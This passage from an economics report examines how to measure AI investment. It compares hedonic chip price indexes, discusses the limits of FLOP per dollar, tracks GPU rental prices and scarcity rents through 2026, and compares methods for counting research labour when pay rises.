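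A rough calculation also shows a large fall in the price of a given level of performance. According to Byrne and colleagues, the average list price of new chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, and SPEC performance rose by about 29 percent a year after 2004. At those rates, the price of a unit of performance fell by about 31 percent a year. The regression gives a fall of more than 40 percent because its estimates of b from 2006 onwards lie between 2.1 and 2.9. At those values, a chip 10 percent faster costs 22 to 31 percent more, so each gain in performance lowers the quality-adjusted price by more than it would if price were proportional to speed.

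Even the 31 percent figure may overstate the price decline. The average launch price of chips with SPEC scores fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, but for chips without scores it fell only from $198 to $170. Some of the apparent decline may therefore reflect a shift in testing from expensive chips to mid-range ones.

In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2021) used Intel's list prices from 1996 to 2014 and reached the opposite conclusion. Flamm compared each price list with the next and controlled for many features, including clock speed, number of cores, memory, power consumption and architecture. The resulting index fell by 50 percent a year from December 2001 to April 2004, but by only 3.5 percent a year from November 2010 to July 2014. The slowdown was uneven, with a decline of 10 percent a year from 2004 to early 2006 and 35 percent over the next three years.

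Flamm blames most of the difference on the use of SPEC scores alone. A feature can change the cost of making a chip, and therefore its price, separately from its effect on speed. In a market that Flamm simulated, the true constant-quality price fell by $10, but a regression that included only speed estimated a fall of $75. Flamm also cites Sawyer and So, who used launch-period prices, as Byrne and colleagues had. When they added technical features to the SPEC scores, the estimated price decline became much smaller.

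To look for hidden discounts, Flamm compared list prices with online retail prices for 163 Intel chips from 2000 to 2010. The relationship between the two did not change noticeably after 2006, as it might have if Intel had begun discounting older chips more heavily. However, the retail data end just before the two indexes diverge most, and large computer makers may have received discounts that retailers did not.

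Flamm's regression can miss price declines because it gives each architecture a separate price level. When a new architecture offers more performance for the money, that level absorbs the gain instead of the gain showing up as a fall in price over time. The index then depends mainly on price changes within architectures already on sale, which makes it similar to a matched-model index. Flamm's own matched-model index fell by 2.3 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014, close to the hedonic figure of 3.5 percent. Both figures would understate the decline if most of the gains came with new architectures.

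The true decline after 2010 was therefore probably between 3.5 and 42 percent a year. Intel's manufacturing costs fell at a rate within this range. According to company figures that Flamm reproduces, the cost of a transistor, the basic switch on a chip, fell by 13 to 18 percent a year between late 2007 and 2012, depending on which of two Intel presentations one uses. Prices may have fallen more slowly than costs, because Intel began a campaign in 2010 to raise its profit margins.

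### FLOP per dollar as a hedonic index

AI forecasters rarely run hedonic regressions, but they use a simple hedonic index whenever they calculate dollars per FLOP. In the equation above, let S be the number of FLOP a chip can perform each second and fix b at 1. Subtracting ln S from both sides gives:

ln (P / S) = a + δ × D

The time effect is now the change in the average logarithm of price per unit of computing speed. An index of dollars per FLOP is therefore a hedonic index with one feature, and the value of that feature is assumed instead of estimated.

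Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, divides the total performance of all AI chips sold each quarter by the total amount buyers spent on them. Dividing spending by the matching price index then gives the total performance bought. This total correctly measures real investment if peak computing speed is all that buyers get from a chip. Otherwise, the estimate has all the faults of the FLOP count.

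The two sides of the microprocessor dispute would criticize this index for different reasons. Byrne and colleagues wanted to measure how fast a chip completes real tasks, but peak FLOP is a technical specification, like clock speed. An index of dollars per unit of clock speed would have worked reasonably well until 2004 but missed most of the improvement after that. Flamm wanted to include every feature that affects demand or cost, but this index includes only one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) comes closer to Byrne and colleagues' approach by tracking the cost of running language models at a fixed level of test performance, but it measures the price of AI output, not of chips.

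A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, but forecasters often need the total number of operations it will perform. To calculate that total, they have to assume how long each chip stays in use. If a new chip is twice as fast for the same price but owners replace it after three years instead of six, a dollar buys no more operations than before.

### What peak speed leaves out

A chip has to move numbers between its memory and its arithmetic units, and slow memory leaves those units waiting. Suppose a task needs six seconds of arithmetic and four seconds of memory transfers. The chip does both at once, so the task takes six seconds. A new chip with three times the arithmetic speed and 1.5 times the memory speed needs two seconds for the arithmetic but about 2.7 seconds for the transfers. The task therefore runs only 2.25 times as fast, even though peak speed has tripled.

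FLOP per dollar overstates progress when memory speed improves more slowly than arithmetic speed. Between Nvidia's A100 and H100, for example, peak arithmetic speed roughly tripled while memory speed rose by about two-thirds. The measure can also understate progress because it leaves out memory size. A chip with more memory can hold more of a large model, so a laboratory may need fewer chips.

Sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China under American export limits, show that buyers care about more than peak speed. By Epoch AI's estimates, the H20 offered only about a third of the H100's peak performance per dollar, yet buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025. Much of this demand arose because those limits kept Chinese companies from buying the H100, but the H20 also had fast memory, which is valuable for running AI models.

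**Links between chips.** Training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Faster links reduce the time they spend waiting, so leaving out improvements in the links understates progress. Leaving out the cost of the links can overstate it. Epoch AI's prices cover the chip and the card or module that holds it, but not the rest of the server. If larger clusters need more cables and switches per chip, the cost of computing falls more slowly than these prices.

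A chip can perform more operations per second if it stores each number in fewer bits, but the results are less exact. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures speed with 32-bit numbers. Newer chips often gain more speed in the less precise formats that AI developers use heavily, so this series probably understates how much performance per dollar has improved for AI.

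Counting every operation equally has the opposite problem, because an 8-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits, so a chip that performs 8-bit operations at twice the rate of 16-bit ones gets the same score in both formats. If AI models work equally well with 8-bit numbers, this adjustment understates the gain from switching to them. It can also overstate progress if a new chip is faster only at 4-bit arithmetic and a laboratory still needs 8-bit numbers.

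Flamm calls energy the main variable cost of computing, but an index of purchase prices ignores it. Suppose a calculation costs $100, with $80 for the chip and $20 for electricity. If a new chip halves the chip cost and cuts the electricity cost by 30 percent, the total falls to $54. The true fall is 46 percent, but the purchase price index shows 50 percent. The index overstates progress when energy use per operation falls more slowly than the purchase price per operation, and understates it when energy use falls faster.

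Real programs never run at a chip's full theoretical speed. If they always reach 40 percent of it, peak FLOP per dollar overstates usable performance per dollar but gives the right growth rate. If the share drops from 40 to 36 percent in a year when peak performance per dollar grows by 49 percent, usable performance per dollar grows by only 34 percent. Software can also raise the share after buyers have installed a chip, and an index based on specifications misses that gain.

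Slow memory and the cost of linking chips probably make FLOP per dollar overstate progress in training large models, while measuring speed only with 32-bit numbers understates it. These biases don't necessarily cancel out. A better index would use the time each chip takes to complete a fixed set of AI tasks and the full cost of the machine and its electricity.

### How fast has FLOP per dollar grown?

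Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, after adjusting for consumer prices. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and the price of a unit of peak performance falls by about a third each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives the same rate.

This average covers only twelve quarters, and its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 percent a year. The trend also depends heavily on the period chosen. In the first 18 months, until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year. Over the next 18 months, it roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

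Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but performs about 200 times as well. Performance per dollar therefore rose by a factor of about 37 over this longer period of nine years, which also averages 49 percent a year. The earlier estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a doubling every two to two and a half years, is 32 to 41 percent a year. The studies cover different chips and measure performance differently, so this gap alone doesn't show that progress has accelerated.

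Epoch AI uses estimated purchase prices from around the time each chip began shipping in large numbers, rather than rental rates or current street prices. It bases its estimates for Nvidia chips on reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders. It lowers its estimate for the H100 from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, but uses a single price for almost every other chip throughout the period. The trend therefore mostly excludes price changes after launch, including any that came from the surge in demand in 2025 and 2026.

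Before adjusting for inflation, a matched-model index for the H100 alone would have fallen by about 7 percent a year, while Epoch AI's overall price per unit of performance fell by about 31 percent a year. By late 2025, the GB300 offered 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, and quarterly spending on the H100 and the similar H200 had fallen from $23 billion to $0.6 billion in just over a year. As with Intel's older chips, the old model's price fell too little to match the new one's performance per dollar, and most buyers switched.

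Shifts in spending between chip companies can also affect the trend. Epoch AI uses the full sale price for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which excludes any profit they would earn by selling the chips. Google's TPU v6e therefore appears to offer about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. If a tenth of spending moved from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, their average performance per dollar would rise by about 15 percent without any new technology or price cut.

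The inflation adjustment matters when forecasters combine this trend with projected spending. Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year with the adjustment and 45 percent without it. A spending forecast that isn't adjusted for inflation needs the lower figure. Using 49 percent instead would overstate the computing power bought in the tenth year by about 31 percent, if both growth rates continued.

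## How have the prices of AI computing moved as demand has grown?

Tracking the rent of a single chip model isolates the market's effect on prices, because an H100 rented in 2026 has the same peak speed as one rented in 2023. The H100 also has a long rental price record, because Nvidia released it just before the AI boom and cloud companies still rent it out.

Two kinds of company rent out most AI chips. *Hyperscalers* are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Neoclouds*, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are younger companies that specialize in AI computing.

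### From shortage to surplus

In 2023, H100s rented for $8 an hour "if you could get them", according to *$2 H100s* (Cheah, 2024). By October 2024, seven resale markets were offering them for less than $2 an hour.

These are extreme prices from a scattered market. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, publishes two steadier series in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. One is a composite index, a weighted average of rental prices across the cloud market. The other comes from a survey of what customers pay per hour under a one-year contract. The table shows the midpoint of the survey's range, which covers the middle half of prices.

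| Period | H100 composite index | H100 one-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $3.05 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.98 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.00 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.40 |

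The contract price fell by 44 percent between early 2023 and October 2025, or about a fifth each year. The composite index fell faster. In late 2023 the index was more than twice the contract price, probably because customers without a contract were competing for the few chips left over.

Korinek and McKelvey found that American spending on AI compute was growing rapidly, yet rents fell. Suppliers were adding capacity quickly, and customers expected Nvidia's Blackwell chips to do the same work for less. Neoclouds had idle chips and undercut one another to rent them out before Blackwell arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

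### The rises of 2026

The one-year contract price then rose 41 percent in six months, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.40 in April 2026. It was then roughly back at its spring 2024 level, even though the chip was two years older. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to image and video generation, and to growing use of open models, which anyone can run on rented chips.

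Many customers could not rent chips at any price. On-demand rental, which lets a customer start and stop at will, had sold out by February. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none available. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market because it sells price data and arranges some rentals, but its survey also recorded the long fall in prices before 2026.

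Providers also raised their list prices. Nebius did so more than once between May and October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). The table compares Nebius's prices with two readings of the wider market. The October list prices come from a Chinese news report, TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The September readings come from Ornn, which runs a trading platform for computing, as reported in Korean in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The November readings are the implied rental prices in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

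| Chip | Nebius list price, May | Nebius list price, from 1 October | Ornn, 7 September | Implied price, 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $4.50 | $3.28 | $2.95 |
| H200 | – | $5.40 | $4.56 | $6.88 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | – | $8.50 | $6.75 | $9.52 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | $6.10 | $9.50 | – | $10.85 |

Nebius raised the prices of its oldest and newest chips by similar proportions, 53 percent for the H100 and 56 percent for the B300. In the market readings, however, the H100's price fell by 10 percent between September and late November, while the B200's rose by 41 percent and the H200's by 51 percent. These changes are approximate because the September and November readings may come from different indexes.

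Comparing chips on the same date avoids this problem. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. Renting an H200 cost 1.4 times as much as renting an H100 in September and 2.3 times as much in November. FLOP per dollar ignores memory, so it could not explain the price difference.

The B200 has roughly 2.3 times the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. In September it cost about 2.1 times as much to rent, so each operation was slightly cheaper on the B200. By late November it cost 3.2 times as much, which made each operation about 40 percent more expensive than on the H100. Renters may have wanted the B200 for its memory and fast links to other chips, or they may have needed more chips than the H100 market could supply in one place.

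### Why the indexes disagree

In mid-October 2026, the average hourly price of an H100 was $2.74 in an index of completed rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29 percent more. The two are not directly comparable, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index covers only neoclouds and gives more weight to large rentals, whose buyers can often negotiate discounts. The advertised figure is the median of 36 listed prices from 34 providers, so a small company counts about as much as a large one.

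List prices for the same chip also vary widely between providers. In 2026, they ranged from $1.38 an hour at the cheapest provider to more than $12 at Microsoft, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). An average over such a range can move a lot when one provider enters or leaves the sample. To reduce this effect, SemiAnalysis designed its composite index to carry forward a provider's last price for a limited time when a new one is missing, and to reject implausibly large jumps. These rules keep out errors, but they could also delay the index's response to a genuine jump.

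The gap between advertised and actual prices distorts a deflator only when the gap changes, because otherwise both prices grow at the same rate. It changed between October 2025 and March 2026, when the composite index fell by 1 percent and the one-year contract price rose by 38 percent. If a laboratory's spending on one-year contracts rose by 38 percent over those months, deflating it by the contract price would show no change in real investment, while deflating it by the composite index would show an increase of 40 percent.

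The way providers set on-demand prices helps explain the difference. They usually keep a price fixed for months, so higher demand first reduces the number of idle chips. They raise the price only once nearly all their machines are rented. SemiAnalysis therefore considers occupancy a better indicator of on-demand conditions than price.

Some of the disagreement comes from volatility. Ornn's H100 price rose 22 percent in the month to 7 September, from $2.69 to $3.28. Nine days later, the index of completed rentals reported by EconoTimes was about $2.62. Monthly or quarterly averages are safer for measuring real investment than any single day's price.

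### Short contracts, long contracts and chips already owned

The price also depends on how long the customer commits. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly revenue that data-centre companies receive per megawatt of capacity.

| Length of commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million |
| Ninety days' notice after an initial period (SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google, estimated by the bank HSBC) | $22–50 million |
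| Three years (recent contracts of the neocloud IREN) | over $20 million |
| Five years (several companies) | $9.7–18.7 million |

A megawatt powers about 480 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to SemiAnalysis' figures. If customers rent them every hour of the year, $40 million per megawatt per year comes to about $9.50 per chip-hour, close to the November prices for Blackwell chips. The five-year contracts come to between $2.30 and $4.45 per chip-hour.

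Only part of this difference is a discount for commitment. The lowest five-year figure comes from Microsoft's contract with IREN, which dates from November 2025, before most of the rise. Sellers also accept less on long contracts because they can borrow against them cheaply. In April 2026, however, the data company Silicon Data found that some long contracts cost more than on-demand rental because companies were desperate to secure future supply (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

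AI laboratories rent most of their neocloud capacity on four- and five-year contracts, so the average price they pay rises much more slowly than the price of new short-term capacity. For example, a laboratory with 90 megawatts on old contracts at $14 million per megawatt a year and 10 megawatts on short contracts at $40 million would spend $1.66 billion a year, an average of $16.6 million per megawatt. Renting another 10 megawatts at the short-term price would raise its spending by 24 percent but its capacity by only 10 percent.

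Companies that own their chips are even better protected. A company that bought H100s in 2023 has already paid for them, so a higher market rent doesn't change the depreciation in its accounts. It also has as many chips as before, so its real investment stays the same. But when the company uses its chips for research, it gives up the rent it could have charged someone else. If rents rise, it may sell computing that it would otherwise have used itself.

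### What makes up the price of a chip

Rents depend partly on the price of a new chip, and most of that price is Nvidia's margin. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, was 57 percent in the fiscal year ending in January 2023, 73 percent the next year and 75 percent the year after, according to its annual reports. Over those two years, the price implied by the margin rose from about 2.3 times the direct cost to four times, so a product whose cost stayed the same would have become about 70 percent more expensive.

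Nvidia's gross margin covers the whole company, so its rise does not mean that every chip became 70 percent more expensive. Data-centre chips have higher margins than the graphics cards Nvidia sells for games, and they made up a growing share of its sales. Nvidia had also written off unsold stock in the first of those years, which lowered the starting margin. Gross margin also pays for research and software, so it exceeds the scarcity rent.

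At the later margin of 75 percent, a $40,000 chip costs about $10,000 to make. According to IntuitionLabs, *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of building an AI chip, up from less than 20 percent two generations earlier. For the $40,000 chip, that share is $3,000 to $4,000. The remaining $6,000 to $7,000 pays for the processor, other parts, and *packaging*, which joins the processor to its memory.

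The effect of costs on prices depends heavily on how sellers set their margins. If high-bandwidth memory doubled in price and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the chip would cost 7.5 to 10 percent more. If Nvidia instead kept its margin at 75 percent, the price would rise by 30 to 40 percent, and three-quarters of the increase would be extra profit.

The memory in the rest of the server has become far more expensive. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types were on track to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. If such memory had made up 5 percent of a server's price, a fivefold increase would add 20 percent to the price of the server. Server makers raised their prices by considerably more than their costs rose. Some neoclouds then delayed or abandoned new data centres because the expected returns had fallen, which tightened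 the rental market further.

Prices depend on physical limits on production as well as on costs. In September 2023, Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, blamed the shortage of AI chips on a lack of packaging capacity and expected it to ease within about eighteen months. In 2026, SemiAnalysis pointed to shortages of memory and of capacity for TSMC's N3 manufacturing process, neither of which more packaging lines alone would relieve.

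Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $89 billion in the quarter ending in July 2026, 117 percent more than a year earlier, according to IntuitionLabs. If the price of a given chip had risen by 20 percent over that year, the quantity sold would still have grown by about 80 percent.

### How much of the rise is scarcity?

Higher production costs cannot directly raise the rental price of old chips, because their owners bought them years ago. They can raise it indirectly, because customers who cannot afford a new server may rent an old chip instead. The owner's extra income is a scarcity rent even when the increase began with expensive memory.

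Nebius' October price list gives some idea of the role of memory. TMTPost reports that the company also raised its hourly rates for ordinary processors by 25 percent, to $0.015 per virtual processor, and for memory by 41 percent, to $0.0045 per gibibyte (about a billion bytes). If an H100 comes with 16 virtual processors and 200 gibibytes of memory, these would cost about $0.31 an hour more than before, nearly half of the $0.65 increase in the H100's own price. This is a generous estimate of the effect of cost, since Nebius had already bought the memory in its existing servers.

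New chips allow a more direct test. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion per gigawatt, or $50 million per megawatt. Paying off one megawatt in five equal yearly instalments costs $12.2 million a year at 7 percent interest and $14.9 million at 15 percent. Electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour adds about $0.9 million a year. Both interest rates are realistic. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7 percent on most of its debt, while buyers of its ordinary bonds now want returns of 15 to 16 percent.

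The total is $13 million to $16 million a year, compared with short-term revenue of about $40 million. Staff, repairs and idle time would add to the cost, but they would have to more than double it to account for the whole price. Scarcity therefore probably makes up more than half of the price of Blackwell chips on short contracts. For five-year contracts, the same calculation leaves little or no scarcity rent for the data-centre company, although Nvidia's margin is part of the $50 million.

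Costs also can't explain most of the increase during 2026. Construction and interest come to between $2.90 and $3.55 per chip-hour. Nebius raised the price of a B300 by $3.40 an hour in five months, and the cost of a data centre would have had to roughly double in that time to account for it. Borrowing at 15 percent instead of 7 percent adds about $0.65 an hour, a fifth of the increase.

The third possible cause is that old chips have become more useful. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) calculates the cost of generating text on different chips at that month's rents. For a model that uses only a small part of its network for each *token* (a piece of a word), generating a million tokens cost $0.12 on the A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020, compared with $0.27 on the H100 and $0.15 on the B200. For a model that uses its whole network, it cost $0.28 on the A100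 and $0.16 on the B200. These figures assume that the chips are always busy, and they combine tests from different set-ups, so small differences between chips may not be real.

Many newer tasks, such as long-running agents and large batches of model evaluations, can tolerate slower answers, so the people running them can move them to whatever hardware is cheapest. Between March and September 2026, the share of on-demand A100s in use rose from 74 to 90 percent. Providers also listed 13 percent more A100s, so the number rented rose by about 37 percent, while the spot price rose by 20 percent. This corresponds to a supply elasticity of about 1.7, which is surprisingly high for such an old chip, but much of the extra supply came from chips that had been idle. Renting out all the remaining idle chips would add only another 11 percent.

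Ornn does not establish that open models caused the recovery in A100 rents. Customers may have rented A100s because they could not get newer chips, which would produce the same figures. At September's rents, the new uses alone could make the A100 only about 25 percent more expensive before the B200 matched it on cost, even on the task that suits the A100 best. A larger rise would require the B200 to stay scarce.

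A price index should not treat these new uses as an improvement in the chip. An A100 that runs a profitable agent performs no more operations per second than it did before, so a laboratory that rents the same number of A100s now pays more for the same amount of computing.

### Will the rise last?

The 2023 shortage eased fairly quickly. The composite index for the H100 fell by 41 percent between the second half of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024, as providers installed more chips. Shortages encourage companies to order early, before prices rise again. SemiAnalysis describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle, but the cycle can reverse if buyers find they have ordered too much.

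In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that a surplus of servers had suddenly built up in the preceding weeks. The implied price of the B300 fell by 5.7 percent in the week to 28 November, perhaps because traders expected supply to improve. The other three chips in the table rose in price that week, the H200 by almost 15 percent, so the surplus had not reached the whole market. Export policy may also have contributed to the surplus. EconoTimes reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and servers meant for those countries could have been offered to other buyers.

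Other evidence suggests that prices could stay high for some time. Nebius' managers indicated they could sell all of the company's 2027 capacity on the terms of its latest contracts. AI laboratories have been renewing contracts for old H100s and H200s, which keeps those chips off the market. SemiAnalysis argues that customers could pay much higher rents when their tools return five to ten times what they cost. It bases this claim largely on its own experience with coding agents, and a high average return is weak evidence about the return on the least valuable tasks, which customers would drop first.

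Ornn's estimates of future rental prices lie between these views. In August, its hourly price for a one-year B200 contract was 98 percent of the one-month price, which implies that prices will fall very little within a year. The implied price for the fourth and fifth years of a contract was 31 percent of the one-month price for the B200 and 47 percent for the H100. Those prices imply declines of about 25 percent a year for the B200 and 17 percent for the H100, close to the rate at which H100 contract prices fell between 2023 and 2025. Ornn's analysts produce these figures and nobody has to trade at them, but they imply a normal loss of value after a delay rather than a sudden collapse.

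Short-term rents could fall the most. If new capacity ended the shortage, competition could push the rent on a Blackwell chip from more than $9 an hour towards the $3 to $4 that covers construction, interest and electricity. That minimum would be higher than in 2025 because memory and borrowing are expensive. The timing depends mostly on how soon suppliers expand memory and wafer production, and on whether customers' spending keeps growing until then.

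## How are researchers counted when their pay rises?

Two researchers with the same job title can differ greatly in how much they achieve, whereas every H100 has the same peak speed. A researcher's productivity can't be looked up like a chip's speed, so economists usually infer it from pay. This is harder when pay for the same ability is also rising.

A *quality-adjusted worker* is a unit of labour in which people are weighted by their productivity. If an engineer counts as one unit and a senior researcher gets as much done as three engineers, a laboratory that hires the researcher adds three units.

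The choice of method can change the answer by a factor of almost two for a hypothetical laboratory whose staff grows by half in a year while its average pay doubles.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 80 at $300,000 | 100 at $450,000 |
| Senior researchers | 20 at $800,000 | 50 at $1.5 million |
| Total staff | 100 | 150 |
| Average pay | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Payroll | $40 million | $120 million |

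Neither group's own pay doubled. The average did because senior researchers, who cost more, went from a fifth of the staff to a third.

### Four ways to count the same staff

Headcount, N, is the number of people at work, and it grew by half. Measuring labour by headcount treats the average employee as equally productive in both years, so the whole rise in average pay counts as a higher price.

S / P is the payroll S divided by a general price index P. The payroll tripled, so if consumer prices rose by 3 percent, S / P grew to 2.91 times its first-year level. As with chips, this measures the general purchasing power that the laboratory's backers gave up. Reading it as an amount of labour assumes that almost all of the extra pay bought more or better work.

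A third method divides the payroll, S, by w, the average wage of skilled workers in the wider economy. If university graduates' pay rose by 5 percent, S / w grew to 2.86 times its first-year level. This method assumes that if the laboratory's pay rises faster than other graduates' pay, its staff have become more productive by the same proportion.

The last method sorts people into groups and weights each group by its pay. Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches developed it in the 1960s to explain American productivity growth, and statistical agencies still use it. The formula is:

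ln (L<sub>2</sub> / L<sub>1</sub>) = Σ v × ln (N<sub>2</sub> / N<sub>1</sub>)

L is labour input, and the subscripts are the two years. N is the number of people in a group, v is the group's share of the payroll averaged over the two years, and Σ means adding up the groups. Engineers received 60 percent of the payroll in the first year and 37.5 percent in the second, so their v is 0.4875. For senior researchers it is 0.5125. The laboratory's result is:

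0.4875 × ln 1.25 + 0.5125 × ln 2.5 = 0.578

Since e<sup>0.578</sup> is 1.78, labour input grew to 1.78 times its first-year level. Headcount rose by 50 percent, and labour input rose by a further 19 percent because of the shift towards senior researchers, which economists call a change in *labour composition*.

| Measure | Research labour in second year, relative to first | Implied rise in the price of labour |
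|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1.5 times | 100% |
| Payroll deflated by general prices | 2.91 times | 3% |
| Payroll divided by a graduate wage | 2.86 times | 5% |
| Headcount weighted by relative pay | 1.78 times | 68% |

The method in the last row counts an increase in everyone's pay as a higher price and a shift towards better-paid groups as more labour. The result depends on how finely statisticians group workers. Agencies usually group them by characteristics such as education and age, which would put a 30-year-old with a doctorate in machine learning in the same group as one with a doctorate in chemistry. A laboratory that replaced its chemists with machine-learning researchers at three times the pay would then show no change in labour input.

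### Why divide by a graduate wage?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a given amount of research still produces as much progress as it used to. It measures the amount of research by dividing R&D spending by the wage of highly educated workers, and calls the result the *effective number of researchers*. By this measure, doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

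Over several decades, wages are a much better deflator for research spending than consumer prices. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers for 40 years while wages rise by 4 percent a year and consumer prices by 2 percent. Its payroll grows almost fivefold. Deflating the payroll by consumer prices makes its research appear to more than double, while deflating it by wages shows no change, which matches the constant number of researchers.

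A general graduate wage is also reasonable to use over such long periods. Unusually high pay in one field attracts students until the advantage shrinks. Any pay difference that lasts for decades probably reflects differences in ability, training or how unpleasant the work is.

This reasoning fails when pay jumps in one occupation and supply has had no time to respond. If AI engineers' pay rises by 30 percent in a year when graduates' pay rises by 4 percent, a laboratory with an unchanged staff appears to have 25 percent more researchers. After three such years, its effective number of researchers would nearly double. Dividing by the pay of AI specialists would avoid the error, but it requires a wage series for people of constant ability.

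The method has another weakness when the budget includes computing. As the OECD explains, the effective number of researchers is the number a budget could pay for if it were spent only on researchers, so it also counts money spent on equipment and materials. This mattered less when most research spending went to pay. Freeman and Salzman, in *Engineering in a Global Economy*, put the pay of scientists and engineers at about three-quarters of R&D spending.

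At Anthropic, a leading AI company, the proportions are nearly reversed. It spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $3.2 billion on staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Some of that computing served customers, and some of the staff did no research, but dividing the total by a graduate's wage would mostly count spending on computing as researchers. It would also get the direction of change wrong. If the price of computing falls by a fifth and graduates' pay rises by 5 percent, a fixed computing budget buys 25 percent more computing but counts as 5 percent fewer researchers. Deflating payroll and computing separately solves this problem.

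Statistical agencies face a similar choice when they measure national research. *Deflating Intangible Investment* (Nakamura, 2021) explains that they cannot track the price of a constant-quality research product, because each project differs from the one before. They can instead use a general deflator or an input-specific one. Unless the statistician adds an estimate of productivity growth, an input-specific deflator implies that researchers never become more productive. That would be a serious fault in a measure of research output, but the aim here is to count the people and equipment used.

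In the American national accounts, the choice between these deflators has hardly mattered. Nakamura reports that the price of R&D rose by 1.9 percent a year from 2006 to 2018, compared with 1.7 percent for GDP as a whole. The two deflators diverged by about 2.4 percent over those twelve years, far less than they diverge in one year in the invented laboratory.

### When relative pay is a good weight

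Employers gain from hiring as long as each new hire adds more than they cost, so if employers compete for staff, pay should be close to what an additional worker contributes. A company that pays a senior researcher $800,000 and an engineer $300,000 presumably expects about 2.7 times as much from the researcher, since it could otherwise have hired more engineers.

Pay can be used to compare the work of different people in the same year, but not one person's work in different years, because the price of the same work can change. The labour-composition method uses pay mainly for comparisons within a year, which limits the error from a scarcity rent.

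In the invented laboratory, for example, senior researchers' pay rose from 2.7 to 3.3 times that of engineers. If the old ratio still reflects productivity, a senior researcher is worth $1.2 million in the second year, and the other $300,000 of their pay is a scarcity rent. Labour grows by a factor of 1.75 when everyone is valued at the first year's pay and 1.82 at the second year's, so the rent distorts the result by at most 4 percent. Dividing total pay by the graduate wage would have counted the rent, and most of the engineers' pay rise, as additional researchers.

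The method can also miss real improvements in quality. If the engineers hired in the second year are much better than the first 80, the method still counts them the same, because they belong to the same group. At the extreme, if better engineers explained the entire doubling of average pay, research labour would have tripled.

One check is to follow the same people, as a matched-model index follows the same chips. If the original 100 employees stayed and received their groups' pay rises, their combined pay rose 65 percent, from $40 million to $66 million. Dividing the threefold growth in payroll by 1.65 gives labour growth of 1.82 times, the same as valuing everyone at the second year's pay. A careful statistician would first subtract the part of each rise that reflected another year's experience.

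A scarcity rent also shrinks when new people enter the occupation. Freeman and Salzman report that companies raised starting pay for petroleum engineers when demand surged in the early 2000s, after decades of little hiring. The number of graduates in the field began to grow within two to three years, and by 2012 was five times its 2005–06 level. Universities responded much faster than Romer had found for computer science. Employers may also be able to recruit from outside universities, since about a third of the 70,000 to 75,000 Americans who graduate in engineering each year take other kinds of jobs that they find more attractive.

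The delay can also turn a shortage into a surplus. Two of the largest petroleum engineering departments limited their growth for this reason, but other universities expanded anyway. When pay falls after a boom, dividing pay by a graduate wage errs in the opposite direction. If the invented laboratory kept all 150 people but average pay dropped from $800,000 to $500,000, its effective number of researchers would fall by more than a third.

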